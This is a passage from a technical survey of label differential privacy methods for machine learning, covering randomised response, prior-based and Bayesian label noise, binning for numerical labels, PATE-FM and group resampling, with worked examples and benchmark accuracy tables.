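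Some methods may also perform better on image benchmarks than in the intended applications. Similar pictures nearly always have the same label, so an algorithm can learn a lot by grouping images without looking at any labels. Ghazi and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, then used a privacy budget of at most ε = 0.05 to estimate how common each label was within each group. These estimates greatly improved accuracy when ε was below 1. But when two impressions of an advertisement are similar, often only one leads to a purchase. Grouping can still help to estimate how often people buy, but it can't recover individual labels in the same way. Results on data such as film ratings, which Ghazi and colleagues also tested, or on the Criteo advertising data that Kalemaj and colleagues used, are therefore more relevant to the intended applications.

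The boundary between the two kinds of task also depends on what an observer can infer from the features. A label can be secret in practice even if the features determine it in principle. For example, a dermatologist may be able to diagnose a mole from a photograph that means nothing to a neighbour. Similarly, a file's contents determine what it does when it runs, but an analyst may need weeks to work that out.

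Training a model can end that secrecy. An accurate skin-cancer model lets the neighbour diagnose photographs almost as well as the dermatologist, including those in the training set. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022) examines this problem, in which a model recovers labels from public features. For an organisation deciding whether to use label DP, the relevant question is therefore how well an observer could guess the labels after a good model is released. The observer's current accuracy may be a poor guide to this.

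### Datasets that do not fit

Label DP most clearly fails to protect people when membership in the dataset reveals the sensitive fact. Suppose 1% of a city's residents have a certain disease, but 90% of the patients at one specialist clinic do. The clinic trains a model to predict which of its patients have the disease, with label DP at ε = 1. Label DP allows the model to reveal that Carol is a patient. An observer who learns this goes from 1% to 90% sure that she has the disease, and the guarantee does not limit that increase. It only ensures that her label cannot then move the probability outside the range from 77% to 96%.

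If everyone in the dataset has the disease and the label is its severity, label differential privacy gives no protection to the most damaging fact about Carol, which is that she has the disease. That fact is the same for every record and does not appear in the label column.

The clinic could add people from the general population to its data, so that membership reveals less. This helps only if the features do not distinguish the two groups. A column naming the referring specialist, for example, would distinguish them.

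Protecting membership as well as labels does not always require many more examples. Beimel and colleagues show that the number needed is of the same order as without privacy when the distribution of the features is public, even if the individual records are not. For the clinic, this might mean that health statistics already show how age and sex are distributed among such patients. A learner can then use public, unlabelled data for the steps that need only features, and access the clinic's records only through a differentially private step. This protects both Carol's label and her presence in the data, although the algorithm may be too slow to use. Where such public data exists, the clinic has little reason to choose label DP.

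In other datasets, the label is not the only sensitive part because the features are consequences of it, as when a prescription for insulin reveals diabetes. *Label Differential Privacy and Private Training Data Release* calls it a strong assumption that features are public and given independently of the label. If the features depend on private labels, adding noise only to the labels can leave privacy arbitrarily weak.

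A more basic problem rules out label DP for predictive text on a phone, where the same words serve as both labels and features. The model learns to predict the next word (the label) from the words before it (the features). If Elena types "my test came back positive" and keeps typing, "positive" is the label of one training record and part of the features of the next. Label DP protects only labels, so it would treat nearly everything she types as public.

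## Adding noise to each label before training

The simplest way to train a model with label DP is to randomise every label once and then train on the noisy labels. Whoever holds a label can randomise it before anyone else sees it, so most methods of this kind work in the local model. They differ in how they add the noise and how the training accounts for it.

### Randomised response with K labels

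If there are K possible labels, randomised response reports the true label with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and each of the other K − 1 labels with probability 1 / (e^ε + K − 1).

This satisfies ε-local label DP because changing the true label changes the probability of any report by a factor of at most e^ε. The probability of reporting s is e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1) if the true label is s and 1 / (e^ε + K − 1) if it is any other label, and the ratio between the two is e^ε.

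The chance of keeping the true label falls quickly as the number of labels grows.

| Number of labels | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.9997 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.97 |

A model can still learn from labels that are mostly wrong, because the wrong reports spread evenly over the other labels. For example, with ten possible labels and ε = 1, about 232 of the reports for 1,000 similar photographs of cats will be "cat" and about 85 will name each of the other nine labels, so "cat" is still the most common report.

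With randomised response, training on the noisy labels is post-processing, so the developer can keep the training code as it is, use any network and go through the data as many times as they like without increasing ε. Methods that protect whole records usually have to limit each record's contribution and add noise at every training step, so large networks take a lot of computation to train.

However, a large network can memorise individual reported labels, including the wrong ones. Ghazi and colleagues reduced this memorisation with mixup, a common technique that trains on weighted averages of two examples and their labels. They chose it for its simplicity and expected other methods for training on noisy labels to work too, perhaps better.

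### Correcting the bias

Randomised response makes the labels look more evenly distributed than they are. If a record with certain features has label j with probability η, the probability q that its report is j is

q = (1 + (e^ε − 1)η) / (e^ε + K − 1).

A larger η always gives a larger q, so the most likely label is also the most likely report. A model that only has to predict the most likely label therefore needs no correction if it has enough data.

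A model that has to estimate probabilities does need one. Suppose 1% of impressions lead to a purchase and the pharmacy randomises the labels at ε = 1. Then 27.4% of the reports say "purchase", and a model trained on them will predict purchases about 27 times too often. The advertising network can solve the equation for η:

η = ((e^ε + K − 1)q − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

This turns 27.4% back into 1%, but it also magnifies errors in q. With two labels and ε = 1, an error of one percentage point in the model's estimate of q becomes an error of 2.2 points in the corrected estimate, which is more than the purchase rate. With 100 labels and the same ε, errors are multiplied by 59.

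The developer can also correct the bias during training. A training algorithm usually changes the model's parameters according to a gradient, which gives the direction that most quickly increases the error on an example, so the algorithm moves the opposite way. The gradient depends on the label. Because the features are public, the developer can calculate the gradient G_k that the example would have under each possible label k. If the report is s, the corrected gradient is

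((e^ε + K − 1)G_s − (G_1 + … + G_K)) / (e^ε − 1).

Averaged over the noise added to the label, the corrected gradient equals the gradient for the true label. Ghazi and colleagues use this correction to prove bounds on the error. Their image experiments use mixup without the correction, so those gradients may be biased.

### Leaving out unlikely labels

Features often make some labels much less likely than others. A photograph that is probably a cat or a dog is unlikely to be a ship, so reporting "ship" mostly adds noise. RRWithPrior, the method that Ghazi and colleagues introduced, uses a prior to leave such labels out. It has four steps:

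1. Sort the labels by their prior probability.
2. For each k from 1 to K, add up the k largest prior probabilities and multiply the sum by e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1). The result is the chance of a correct report if only the k most likely labels remain.
3. Choose the k with the highest chance.
4. If the true label is one of these k labels, apply randomised response to them. Otherwise, report one of them at random, each with probability 1/k.

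For example, suppose ε = 1 and the prior for four labels is 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Labels kept | Chance that the true label is among them | Chance of then reporting it | Chance of a correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

RRWithPrior keeps two labels and reports the true label 66% of the time, compared with 48% for plain randomised response. But when the true label is one of the two unlikely labels it drops, the report is always wrong.

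The method satisfies ε-local label DP. In the example, the probability of reporting the first label is 0.73 if it is the true label, 0.27 if the true label is the second, and 0.5 if it is either of the others. No two of these probabilities differ by more than a factor of e. The omitted labels have probability zero whatever the true label is, so leaving them out reveals nothing about it. The choice of k also reveals nothing, as long as the prior does not depend on the label being randomised. A bad prior reduces accuracy but does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

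Ghazi and colleagues proved that, if the prior is right, no ε-DP way of randomising a label has a higher chance of reporting the correct one than randomised response on the k most likely labels, with the best choice of k. Their proof treats the probability of keeping each label as a variable. Differential privacy limits these variables jointly, because a label that the method often reports when it is true must also appear fairly often when it is false. The goal and the limits are both linear in the variables, so the problem is a linear programme, and some corner of the permitted region gives the best value. Apart from the corner where every variable is zero, each corner corresponds to randomised response on some subset of the labels, and the best subset of size k contains the k most likely ones.

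Whenever the most likely label is more than e^ε times as likely as the next one, RRWithPrior keeps only that label and reports it whatever the true label is. The report may be correct, but it carries no information about the person, so training on it only teaches the model what the prior already contained.

That is a serious problem for rare events. If the prior probability that an impression leads to a purchase is 1%, RRWithPrior always reports "no purchase" when ε is below 4.6. These reports are correct 99% of the time, but they are useless for predicting purchases. Plain randomised response at ε = 1 is correct only 73% of the time, but a model can learn from its reports. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise the same general objection in *Enhancing Learning with Label Local Differential Privacy by Vector Approximation*, that maximising the chance of a correct report does not always minimise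 a classifier's errors.

### Training in stages

A prior can come from public data, knowledge of the field or an earlier model. When none of these is available, Ghazi and colleagues build a prior from the noisy labels by training in stages.

The developer first divides the records into parts without looking at the labels. In the first stage, every label is equally likely under the prior, so RRWithPrior is the same as plain randomised response. The developer trains a model on the reports from the first part and uses it to predict label probabilities from the features of each record in the second part. These probabilities become that record's prior. RRWithPrior then randomises the labels in the second part, and the developer trains a new model on the reports from both parts. Further stages work the same way.

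The whole procedure has the same ε as a single report because it uses each true label only once. Suppose David is in the second part and his label changes. The first model doesn't depend on his label, so his prior stays the same, and the probability of his report changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Everything afterwards depends on his label only through that report. If the developer randomised David's label again with a better prior, he would have two reports at ε each, and his guarantee would weaken to 2ε.

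The developer can still reuse the old reports. Ghazi and colleagues started the second stage from the first stage's model and dropped early reports to which this model assigned a low probability. In one CIFAR-10 experiment at ε = 2, they used 65% of the images in the first stage. For the other 35%, RRWithPrior kept an average of 1.86 of the ten labels. The correct label was among the first model's top two predictions for about 90% of test images, so the shorter list seldom excluded it.

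Making the first part of the data larger gives a better prior but leaves fewer labels to benefit from it. In the paper's experiments, slightly more than half of the data was a good size for the first part. A third stage added one or two percentage points of accuracy, and using more than four stages brought diminishing returns on some datasets.

Stages also slow data collection, because people in the second part can't randomise their labels until a model has been trained on the first part. This may be easy for a pharmacy that has all its sales on file, but it is harder in a survey.

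### Adding noise first and using the prior later

RRWithPrior fixes the prior before it randomises a label, so a better prior learned later can't help with that label. Malek and colleagues reversed the order in ALIBI (Additive Laplace with Iterative Bayesian Inference), which adds noise to all the labels at the start and then reinterprets the noisy values as the model improves.

ALIBI first writes each label as a one-hot vector, a list of K numbers with a 1 in the position of the true label and 0 everywhere else. Changing the label lowers one number by 1 and raises another by 1, so the vector has a sensitivity of 2. ALIBI then adds independent Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to every number. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so it usually hides which number was the 1.

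During training, ALIBI combines each noisy vector o = (o₁, …, o_K) with the model's current prediction for that record. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the true label is c is proportional to

(the model's probability for c) × exp(−(ε/2) · d_c),

where d_c is the total distance between the numbers in o and the one-hot vector for c. The model then trains on these probabilities instead of a single label. The next time training reaches the record, ALIBI repeats the calculation with the updated prediction. The noisy vector stays the same, so the repetition is post-processing and uses no more ε.

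For example, suppose the labels are cat, dog and horse, ε = 2, and a photograph of a cat has the noisy vector (0.7, 0.4, −0.9). The distances are 1.6 for cat, 2.2 for dog and 3.0 for horse. If an untrained model assigns the three labels equal probabilities, Bayes' rule gives 56% for cat, 31% for dog and 14% for horse. Later, the model may have learned enough from other photographs to predict 80%, 15% and 5%. Bayes' rule then gives 89%, 9% and 1% for the same noisy vector.

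The model learns from the noisy vectors as well as from its own guesses. Each vector shifts the probabilities a little, changing the odds between any two labels by a factor of at most e^ε. These shifts favour the true label on average, so over thousands of similar photographs they can correct a wrong prediction. The procedure closely resembles expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when some of the data are hidden.

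Malek and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise, which has thinner tails than Laplace noise. It needed ε = 19 to reach 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas ALIBI reached 94.0% at ε = 8.

### Reporting a vector of random bits

When there are many labels, a single reported label can't be right very often. Zhao and colleagues show that any ε-DP method that reports one label keeps the true one with probability at most e^ε / K, averaged over the K labels. For 100 labels at ε = 1, this bound is less than 3%.

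Their alternative, vector approximation, reports K bits, one for each possible label. The bit for the true label is 1 with probability e^(ε/2) / (1 + e^(ε/2)), and every other bit is 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^(ε/2)). At ε = 1, these probabilities are 62% and 38%, however many labels there are. The method is a simple form of RAPPOR, a 2014 technique for collecting statistics from many users.

The method is private because changing the label from "cat" to "dog" affects only the cat bit and the dog bit. The probability of each bit's value changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Since the bits are independent, the probability of the whole vector changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) × e^(ε/2) = e^ε.

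With 100 labels at ε = 1, the vector contains about 38 ones, so it says very little about any one photograph. The information appears when the model averages over many similar ones. If the true label is j with probability η, then bit j is 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(ε/2)) + η · (e^(ε/2) − 1) / (e^(ε/2) + 1).

At ε = 1, that is 0.38 + 0.24η. The developer trains a network with K outputs, each predicting one bit, and chooses the label with the highest output. The network needs a small change because ordinary classifiers force their outputs to add up to 1, and the bits don't have to add up to 1.

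The benefit of bit vectors depends on K, the number of possible labels. Suppose many similar records share one label, and we want to distinguish it from one particular wrong label at ε = 1. With 100 possible labels, randomised response needs about 16 times as many records as bit vectors to do this equally well. With ten labels, it needs about 1.8 times as many. With two, it needs only about half as many, so bit vectors are a poor choice for a question with two answers, such as whether someone bought a product.

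In a test with artificial data, Zhao and colleagues increased the number of classes to 50 while keeping the overlap between neighbouring classes about the same. Their method's accuracy stayed roughly level. With many classes, it was more accurate than randomised response, two-stage training and ALIBI.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The tables show the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, in 10 and 100 categories respectively. The first two rows are from Ghazi and colleagues (2021), the third is from Malek and colleagues (2021), and the last is from Zhao and colleagues (2025).

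| CIFAR-10 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 60.0 | 82.4 | 89.9 | 92.6 | 94.7 |
| Two-stage training | 63.7 | 86.1 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 94.5 |
| ALIBI | 71.0 | 84.2 (ε = 2.1) | – | – | 94.0 |
| Vector approximation | 75.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 93.2 | – |

| CIFAR-100 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 21.0 | 46.3 | 68.3 | 73.6 |
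| Two-stage training | 28.7 | 50.2 | 70.6 | 74.1 |
| ALIBI | 55.0 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 74.4 |
| Vector approximation | 67.7 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

Without noise, these networks reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and between 76% and 79% on CIFAR-100. They are small by current standards, but researchers have kept using them so that results stay comparable. The tables therefore show how methods have improved relative to each other, and a stronger network might do much better at the same ε.

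The choice of method matters most when ε is small and there are many labels. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 3, accuracy was 21% with randomised response and 68% with vector approximation. At ε = 8, all four methods are within a percentage point because there is hardly any noise. Randomised response at that setting changes only about 150 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10. Anyone who sees the reported labels can learn nearly every true label, so high accuracy at ε = 8 is weak evidence of how well a method combines accuracy with privacy.

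Some of the differences may come from the training rather than the noise. Malek and colleagues took the two-stage figures from the earlier paper, and their network was about three points better on CIFAR-100 even without privacy. That could explain the gap of less than one point at ε = 6, but it can't explain the 26-point gap at ε = 3. Zhao and colleagues also copied the CIFAR figures for the older methods.

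They did run every method themselves on two easier datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothes in ten categories, vector approximation reached 75.7% at ε = 0.5, and the best of the others reached 60.1%. At ε = 2, its lead shrank to less than one point. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, two-stage training reached 91.8% at ε = 1, while plain randomised response reached 95.3%. Ghazi and colleagues had found two stages slightly better on the same dataset at the same ε, so the value of stages seems to depend on how carefully someone tunes them.

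All three papers report the best results from various settings without counting the privacy loss from tuning. A developer who compared settings on private labels would have to use part of the ε budget to do so, and the real accuracy at a given ε would be somewhat lower.

Film ratings are closer to the intended applications than photographs are. Ghazi and colleagues treated the ratings in the MovieLens dataset as categories and used the average rating under the model's probabilities as the prediction. At ε = 3, the typical error was 0.902 stars with one training stage and 0.891 with two, compared with 0.868 without noise. The noise increased the error only slightly, but ε applied to each rating separately, and a viewer may have hundreds of ratings.

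### Rare labels and BlockRR

The CIFAR datasets have the same number of images in every category. In practice, some labels are much rarer than others, and RRWithPrior may never output the rare ones. A model trained on its output can then fail to recognise whole categories.

*BlockRR* (Liu and Ding, 2026) is a compromise that favours common labels but can still report rare ones. It uses a small part of the data to estimate how common each label is, then divides the labels into common and rare groups. A setting l controls how many of the most common labels get extra weight when the true label is rare. At l = 0, the method is the same as plain randomised response.

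Suppose the prior is again 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, with ε = 1, l = 2 and the first two labels counted as common. BlockRR keeps a common label with probability 53% and a rare one with probability 37%. RRWithPrior keeps a common label with probability 73% and never keeps a rare one, while randomised response keeps every label with probability 48%. Overall, BlockRR reports the correct label 52% of the time, which is much closer to randomised response than to RRWithPrior.

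Liu and Ding tested the methods on a version of CIFAR-10 with 4,500 to 5,000 training images in each of six categories and 1,000 to 1,500 in each of the other four. The test set had the same imbalance. The table shows each method's accuracy on the whole test set, followed by the average of its accuracies on the ten categories, which weights all categories equally.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
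| Randomised response | 53.7 / 46.0 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 87.7 / 87.2 |
| RRWithPrior | 54.9 / 38.4 | 73.2 / 50.1 | 83.4 / 70.9 |
| BlockRR | 55.1 / 43.3 | 78.9 / 74.0 | 87.6 / 86.1 |

BlockRR avoids most of the damage that RRWithPrior does to rare categories. Its advantage over plain randomised response is much less clear. The differences in overall accuracy are smaller than the variation between training runs, and randomised response has the higher average accuracy across categories at all three values of ε. When the four rare categories had even fewer images, 400 to 700 each, BlockRR gained 2.4 points in overall accuracy at ε = 1. At ε = 2, it gained almost nothing overall, and its average across categories was 60%, against 68% for randomised response. For ε of 4 or more, BlockRR with the paper's settings is essentially the same as randomised response.

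These results suggest that a developer who cares about rare labels should start with plain randomised response. A fraud detector or a model for a rare illness is useful only if it recognises the rare label, and a method that favours common labels makes that harder.

### Numerical labels and bins

An income can take thousands of values, and if the true income is 60,000, reporting 61,000 does much less harm than reporting 180,000. Randomised response is equally likely to report either. Laplace noise makes small errors more likely than large ones, but the local model requires too much noise. For incomes between 20,000 and 180,000, its standard deviation at ε = 1 is about 226,000.

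In *Regression with Label Differential Privacy*, Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2022) instead group the values into bins, each an interval represented by one number. Their method finds the bin that contains the true value and applies randomised response to the bins. With d bins, it reports the right bin's number with probability e^ε / (e^ε + d − 1). They proved that, for a known prior and the usual error measures, some choice of bins gives the smallest expected error of any ε-DP method.

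Using more bins describes the values more precisely but makes a wrong report more likely. Suppose four incomes, 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 180,000, are equally common and ε = 1. If all four share one bin, every report is the average, 75,000, and the typical error is about 62,000. Four separate bins reduce the error to 59,000. Two bins, one for the three lower incomes and one for the highest, work best, with an error of 57,000.

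The numbers that represent these two bins are about 55,000 and 107,000. The upper bin includes an income of 180,000, but its number is much lower because 27% of the people with lower incomes will also report that bin, and a number closer to 180,000 would make their errors larger.

With four incomes, it is easy to try all eight ways of dividing them into intervals. With 400 possible values there are 2³⁹⁹ ways, so Ghazi and colleagues use dynamic programming, which builds the best solution from solutions to smaller problems:

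1. For every possible interval, find the number that best represents it. A value inside the interval counts e^ε times as much as one outside, since it is e^ε times as likely to produce that report. Record the resulting error as the interval's cost.
2. Find the cheapest way to divide the lowest i values into j intervals. To do this, try every starting point for the last interval and add its cost to the cheapest division of the values below it, which the algorithm has already found.
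3. Once the algorithm has covered all the values, divide the total cost for each number of bins d by e^ε + d − 1 and choose the d with the lowest result.

This works because an interval's cost does not depend on where the other intervals begin and end.

The method depends on how common each label value is. If this is unknown, the party that holds all the labels can divide the total privacy budget ε between a noisy count of each value and the reports. This suits an online shop that holds the sales figures for an advertising network's customers, because the shop can choose the bins without seeing any features and needs to send only one message.

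Ghazi and colleagues tested this on 1.7 million purchases from Criteo, an advertising company. The model predicted how much each customer spent, with amounts capped at €400. At ε = 3, the method produced three bins, represented by roughly €50, €100 and €250. The table gives the typical error in euros, which is the square root of the mean squared error reported in the paper.

| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
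|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the labels, Laplace noise | 217 | 190 | 120 | 57 |
| Error in the labels, bins | 105 | 100 | 68 | 13 |
| Error of the trained model, Laplace noise | 136 | 117 | 82 | 68 |
| Error of the trained model, bins | 104 | 99 | 75 | 66 |

Without noise, the model's error was €66. Bins did better than Laplace noise at every ε, but at small ε the model still learned very little about individual customers. At ε = 0.05, its error levelled off at about €106, which is probably the error from predicting the average purchase for everybody. At ε = 0.5, the error was only €2 lower.

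### Why bias matters for numerical labels

Bins keep the error in each label small by pulling every report towards the middle. In the example with four incomes, a person who earns 20,000 reports 69,000 on average, and a person who earns 180,000 reports 93,000. Averaging more reports does not remove this bias.

A randomiser is unbiased if, for every true value, its reports average to that value. In *Optimal Unbiased Randomizers for Regression with Label Differential Privacy*, Badanidiyuru, Ghazi and colleagues (2023) proved that, for squared error and similar measures, the best predictor for the noisy labels is also the best predictor for the true labels, whatever the data, if and only if the randomiser is unbiased.

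In their example, the labels are 0, 1 and 2, and two groups of records have average labels of 0.4 and 0.7. With the best bins for ε = 0.5, the groups' average reports are 0.542 and 0.558, so even a model trained on unlimited data would predict almost the same value for both. The squared error rises by only about 4%, because most of the variation is within the groups, but a user who wants to know how the groups differ loses nearly all of that information.

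An unbiased randomiser has to report more extreme values to make up for the noise. For the four incomes at ε = 1, one can apply randomised response and then replace the four possible outputs with −108,000, −41,000, 25,000 and 424,000. A person who earns 180,000 then reports 424,000 with probability 48% and each of the other numbers with probability 17%, so their report is 180,000 on average. The reported values can be negative, even though incomes are not, because they only have to be right on average.

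A single unbiased report now has a typical error of 198,000, compared with 57,000 for bins. Unbiased reports are better when a model can average over enough people. Suppose a group of people with the same features all earn 20,000. With bins, the average of their reports is about 49,000 too high, however large the group is. The average of unbiased reports has a smaller typical error once the group has about 16 people, and with 1,000 people its error is about 6,000.

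Badanidiyuru and colleagues use a linear programme to find better unbiased randomisers than this one. The unknowns are the probabilities of each report given each true value. The programme minimises the expected squared error of the reports under three constraints: the probabilities for each true value add up to 1, they satisfy ε-DP, and the average report equals the true value. They proved that some optimal solution needs at most twice as many different reports as there are labels. In their experiments, the reports again lay outside the range of the true values. The labels were much noisier than with bins, but the trained models were more accurate on several real datasets.

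Laplace noise is also unbiased, as long as nobody clips the noisy labels. A developer who replaces negative incomes with zero because they look like mistakes introduces bias. This does little harm to a single published count, but in training data it shifts thousands of labels upward.

### Reports near the true value

If one bin ends at 60,000, two people who earn 59,000 and 61,000 fall into different bins and usually give very different reports. The 2026 method RPWithPrior avoids this by centring the most likely reports on each person's own value.

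In the form that Liu and Ding give, the method first uses the prior to choose an interval from A₁ to A₂ that contains the more common values. It also fixes a distance w. For a true value y inside the interval, the report comes from the slightly wider range between A₁ − w and A₂ + w. The probability density is 1/γ within a distance w of y and e^−ε/γ in the rest of the range, where

γ = 2w + e^−ε(A₂ − A₁).

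If y lies outside the interval, every report in the range is equally likely. The density at any point therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε when y changes, which gives ε-local label DP.

Suppose the interval runs from 20,000 to 100,000, w is 10,000 and ε = 1. A person who earns 30,000 has a 40% chance of reporting a value between 20,000 and 40,000. Otherwise, the report is equally likely to fall anywhere else between 10,000 and 110,000. A person who earns 180,000 is outside the interval, so their report gives no information about their income beyond that fact.

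RPWithPrior is a continuous counterpart of RRWithPrior and has a similar weakness with rare values. It is also biased. The person who earns 30,000 reports about 52,000 on average, so a model that learns to predict the average report will overestimate the incomes of people like them, no matter how many reports it is trained on.

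## Training when a curator holds the labels and everyone may see the features

A trusted curator who holds the true labels can combine many of them in a vote, an average or a training step, then add noise once to the result. This takes far less noise than randomising each label.

The curator can also use the features without weakening the privacy guarantee. They can train a network on the features alone, group similar records, or compute how each record would affect the model under every possible label.

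### Learning from unlabelled records: PATE-FM

Malek and colleagues, who developed ALIBI, also built PATE-FM from two existing techniques. PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) trains many models, called teachers, on separate parts of the private data. The teachers vote on labels for a public, unlabelled dataset, and a student model trains on the resulting labels. A suitable public dataset can be hard to find, but under label DP the curator can instead use the private dataset with its labels removed.

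FixMatch trains a model on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The partly trained model predicts the label of a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image. If the prediction is confident enough, FixMatch uses it as the label for a heavily distorted copy of the same image.

PATE-FM combines them as follows:

1. Split the labelled records into equal parts and train one teacher on each with FixMatch. A teacher sees the labels in its own part and the features of every record.
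2. Pick a random record, ignore its label, and let every teacher vote on what the label should be.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the vote counts. If the highest result is below a threshold, skip the record.
4. Otherwise, add fresh noise to the original counts and give the record the label with the highest result.
5. Once enough records have labels, train the student with FixMatch on these labels and all the features. Release only the student.

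David's label affects only one teacher. If it changes, that teacher may change its vote on each record, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. The noise hides this difference. Each record the teachers vote on uses some of the privacy budget, but training the student uses no more because it is post-processing.

With more teachers, each vote matters less, so the curator can add more noise, but each teacher has fewer labels to learn from. The table shows the results at δ = 10⁻⁵.

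| Dataset | Teachers | Labels given to the student | Accuracy of the noisy vote | Accuracy of the student | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 500 | 90.8% | 93.7% | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 250 | 60.8% | 86.9% | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 250 | 36.4% | 73.4% | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 9,400 | 74.0% | 69.9% | 715 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1,000 | 55.0% | 50.0% | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1,000 | 28.8% | 30.5% | 7.9 |

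On CIFAR-10, ALIBI needed ε = 8 to reach 94.0% accuracy. PATE-FM's student model can be much more accurate than the labels it receives, because it also learns from 50,000 unlabelled images.

The ε of 1.6 seems to depend on how strongly these teachers agreed. When nearly all the teachers agree, one changed vote is very unlikely to change the winner, so the privacy loss is smaller. For the least favourable votes, the same noise over 500 answers gives an ε between 7 and 8. A developer therefore can't promise ε = 1.6 for a new dataset before seeing the votes.

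PATE-FM does badly on CIFAR-100 because each category has only 500 training images. With 100 teachers, each gets about five labelled examples per category. Using 20 teachers raises this to about 25, but each vote is then such a large share of the total that the curator can add very little noise. A bound of ε = 715 gives no practical privacy guarantee, although an attack by Malek and colleagues recovered far less than the bound allows.

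PATE-FM trains many teachers, so it used 1,000 to 1,500 times as much computation as ALIBI. It also relies on distortions that leave the label unchanged. A cropped picture of a cat still shows a cat, but it is unclear how to alter an advertising record and be sure that the person would still have bought the product.

### Resampling labels within groups of similar records

Esfandiari and colleagues randomise every label, but draw the replacement from the labels of similar records. In the central version, the curator does the following:

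1. Group the records by their features.
2. In each group of s records, calculate the share of each label and add Laplace noise of scale σ/s to it.
3. Raise any share below a minimum τ to that minimum, then adjust the shares so that they add up to 1.
4. Keep each true label with probability 1 − λ. Otherwise, replace it with a label drawn at random according to the group's noisy shares.
5. Release the features and new labels, with a modified error measure that can correct for the replacements.

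Changing one label lowers one share by 1/s and raises another by 1/s, so publishing the noisy shares costs 2/σ. The paper's proof counts only 1/σ, which covers just one of the two changes. Step 4 costs at most

ln(1 + (1 − λ) / (λτ)).

The minimum τ matters because a label with a share of zero could appear in the output only if it was someone's true label.

Suppose a group contains 1,000 photographs and σ = 20, so the noisy shares use ε = 0.1. These shares are 80% cat, 10% dog and 10% horse. With τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.853, replacing the labels uses another ε = 1. If the noisy shares are about right, 71% of the released labels are correct, compared with 60% for randomised response at the same total ε. The gain comes from the common label, since a cat keeps its label 83% of the time and a dog only 23%.

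Large groups make the shares more accurate. In the example, the noise in each share has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. In a group of 50, it would be 57 points, and the shares would be useless.

The records in each group also need to have similar label probabilities. The paper measures how much they vary with heterogeneity, φ, which is the difference between a record's label probabilities and its group's, summed over the labels and averaged over all records. If every impression in a group has a 1% chance of leading to a purchase, the group adds nothing to φ, even though a few impressions lead to purchases and most don't. Merging groups makes them larger but usually increases φ.

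Esfandiari and colleagues prove a bound on the excess risk, which is how much larger the model's expected error is than that of the best model of the same type. With n records, K labels and a model type of complexity d, the bound is roughly

K√(d/n) + K²φ / (1 + (e^ε − 1)φ),

if every group has at least 1/(φε) records. The first term does not contain ε, and for two labels it shrinks as fast as it would without privacy. The second term stays the same however much data there is. At small ε it is about K²φ, so with ten labels, a φ of just 0.01 makes it about 1, the largest error possible on the paper's scale. The bound is therefore most informative when there are few labels. The modified error measure can remove the second term, but this multiplies the first by 1/(1 − λ), or about 7 in the example.

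Some dependence on group size is unavoidable. The paper proves that if groups are much smaller than the number of possible labels, no method with a fixed ε can reliably list which labels occur in each group.

In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the curator sorted each training set into 100 groups and trained a simple linear classifier. Resampling was more accurate than plain randomised response over a wide range of ε. At ε = 0.5, accuracy dropped sharply when there were very few groups, because each group then contained many kinds of image.

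Curators can also use groups to protect numerical labels. *PriorBoost* (Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni, 2024) sorts records by predicted label, groups neighbouring records and publishes only each group's noisy average label. The first groups are random, and a model trained on their averages helps to group the remaining records. For incomes up to 200,000 at ε = 1, the average of 50 people needs noise with a standard deviation of about 5,700, compared with 283,000 for one person's income. Larger groups need less noise but hide more differences between people.

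The grouping must not depend on the true labels that will be averaged. *PriorBoost* meets this condition because it uses new records at each stage. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (2024) also considers grouping records by their own labels, but in that case it first adds noise to every label, which loses much of the benefit of averaging.

### A version without a central store

Esfandiari and colleagues also describe a version for two labels in which people exchange labels directly. Each person flips their own label with a small probability, then asks a random member of their group for that member's noisy label. With a set probability, the person who asked sends the label they received to the developer along with their own features.

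The developer receives David's features with a label that is probably someone else's. Labels are harder to link to their owners in larger groups, so each person needs to add less noise. If each group has at least 1/(φε²) members, the excess risk is at most roughly √(d/(εn)) + φ.

David's label is less protected from the group member who receives it than from the developer. If people flip their labels with probability 10%, this member sees a single report with ε = 2.2.

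Leaving out some labels would not give the same protection. The features are public, so the developer would see whose labels were missing and know that every remaining label was matched to the right person.

### Removing noise from gradients: LabelDP-Pro

DP-SGD is the standard method for row-level private training. It computes the gradient of each record in a random batch, shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, and adds Gaussian noise to their sum before updating the model. The noise hides the contribution of any one record, so the method protects the features as well as the label.

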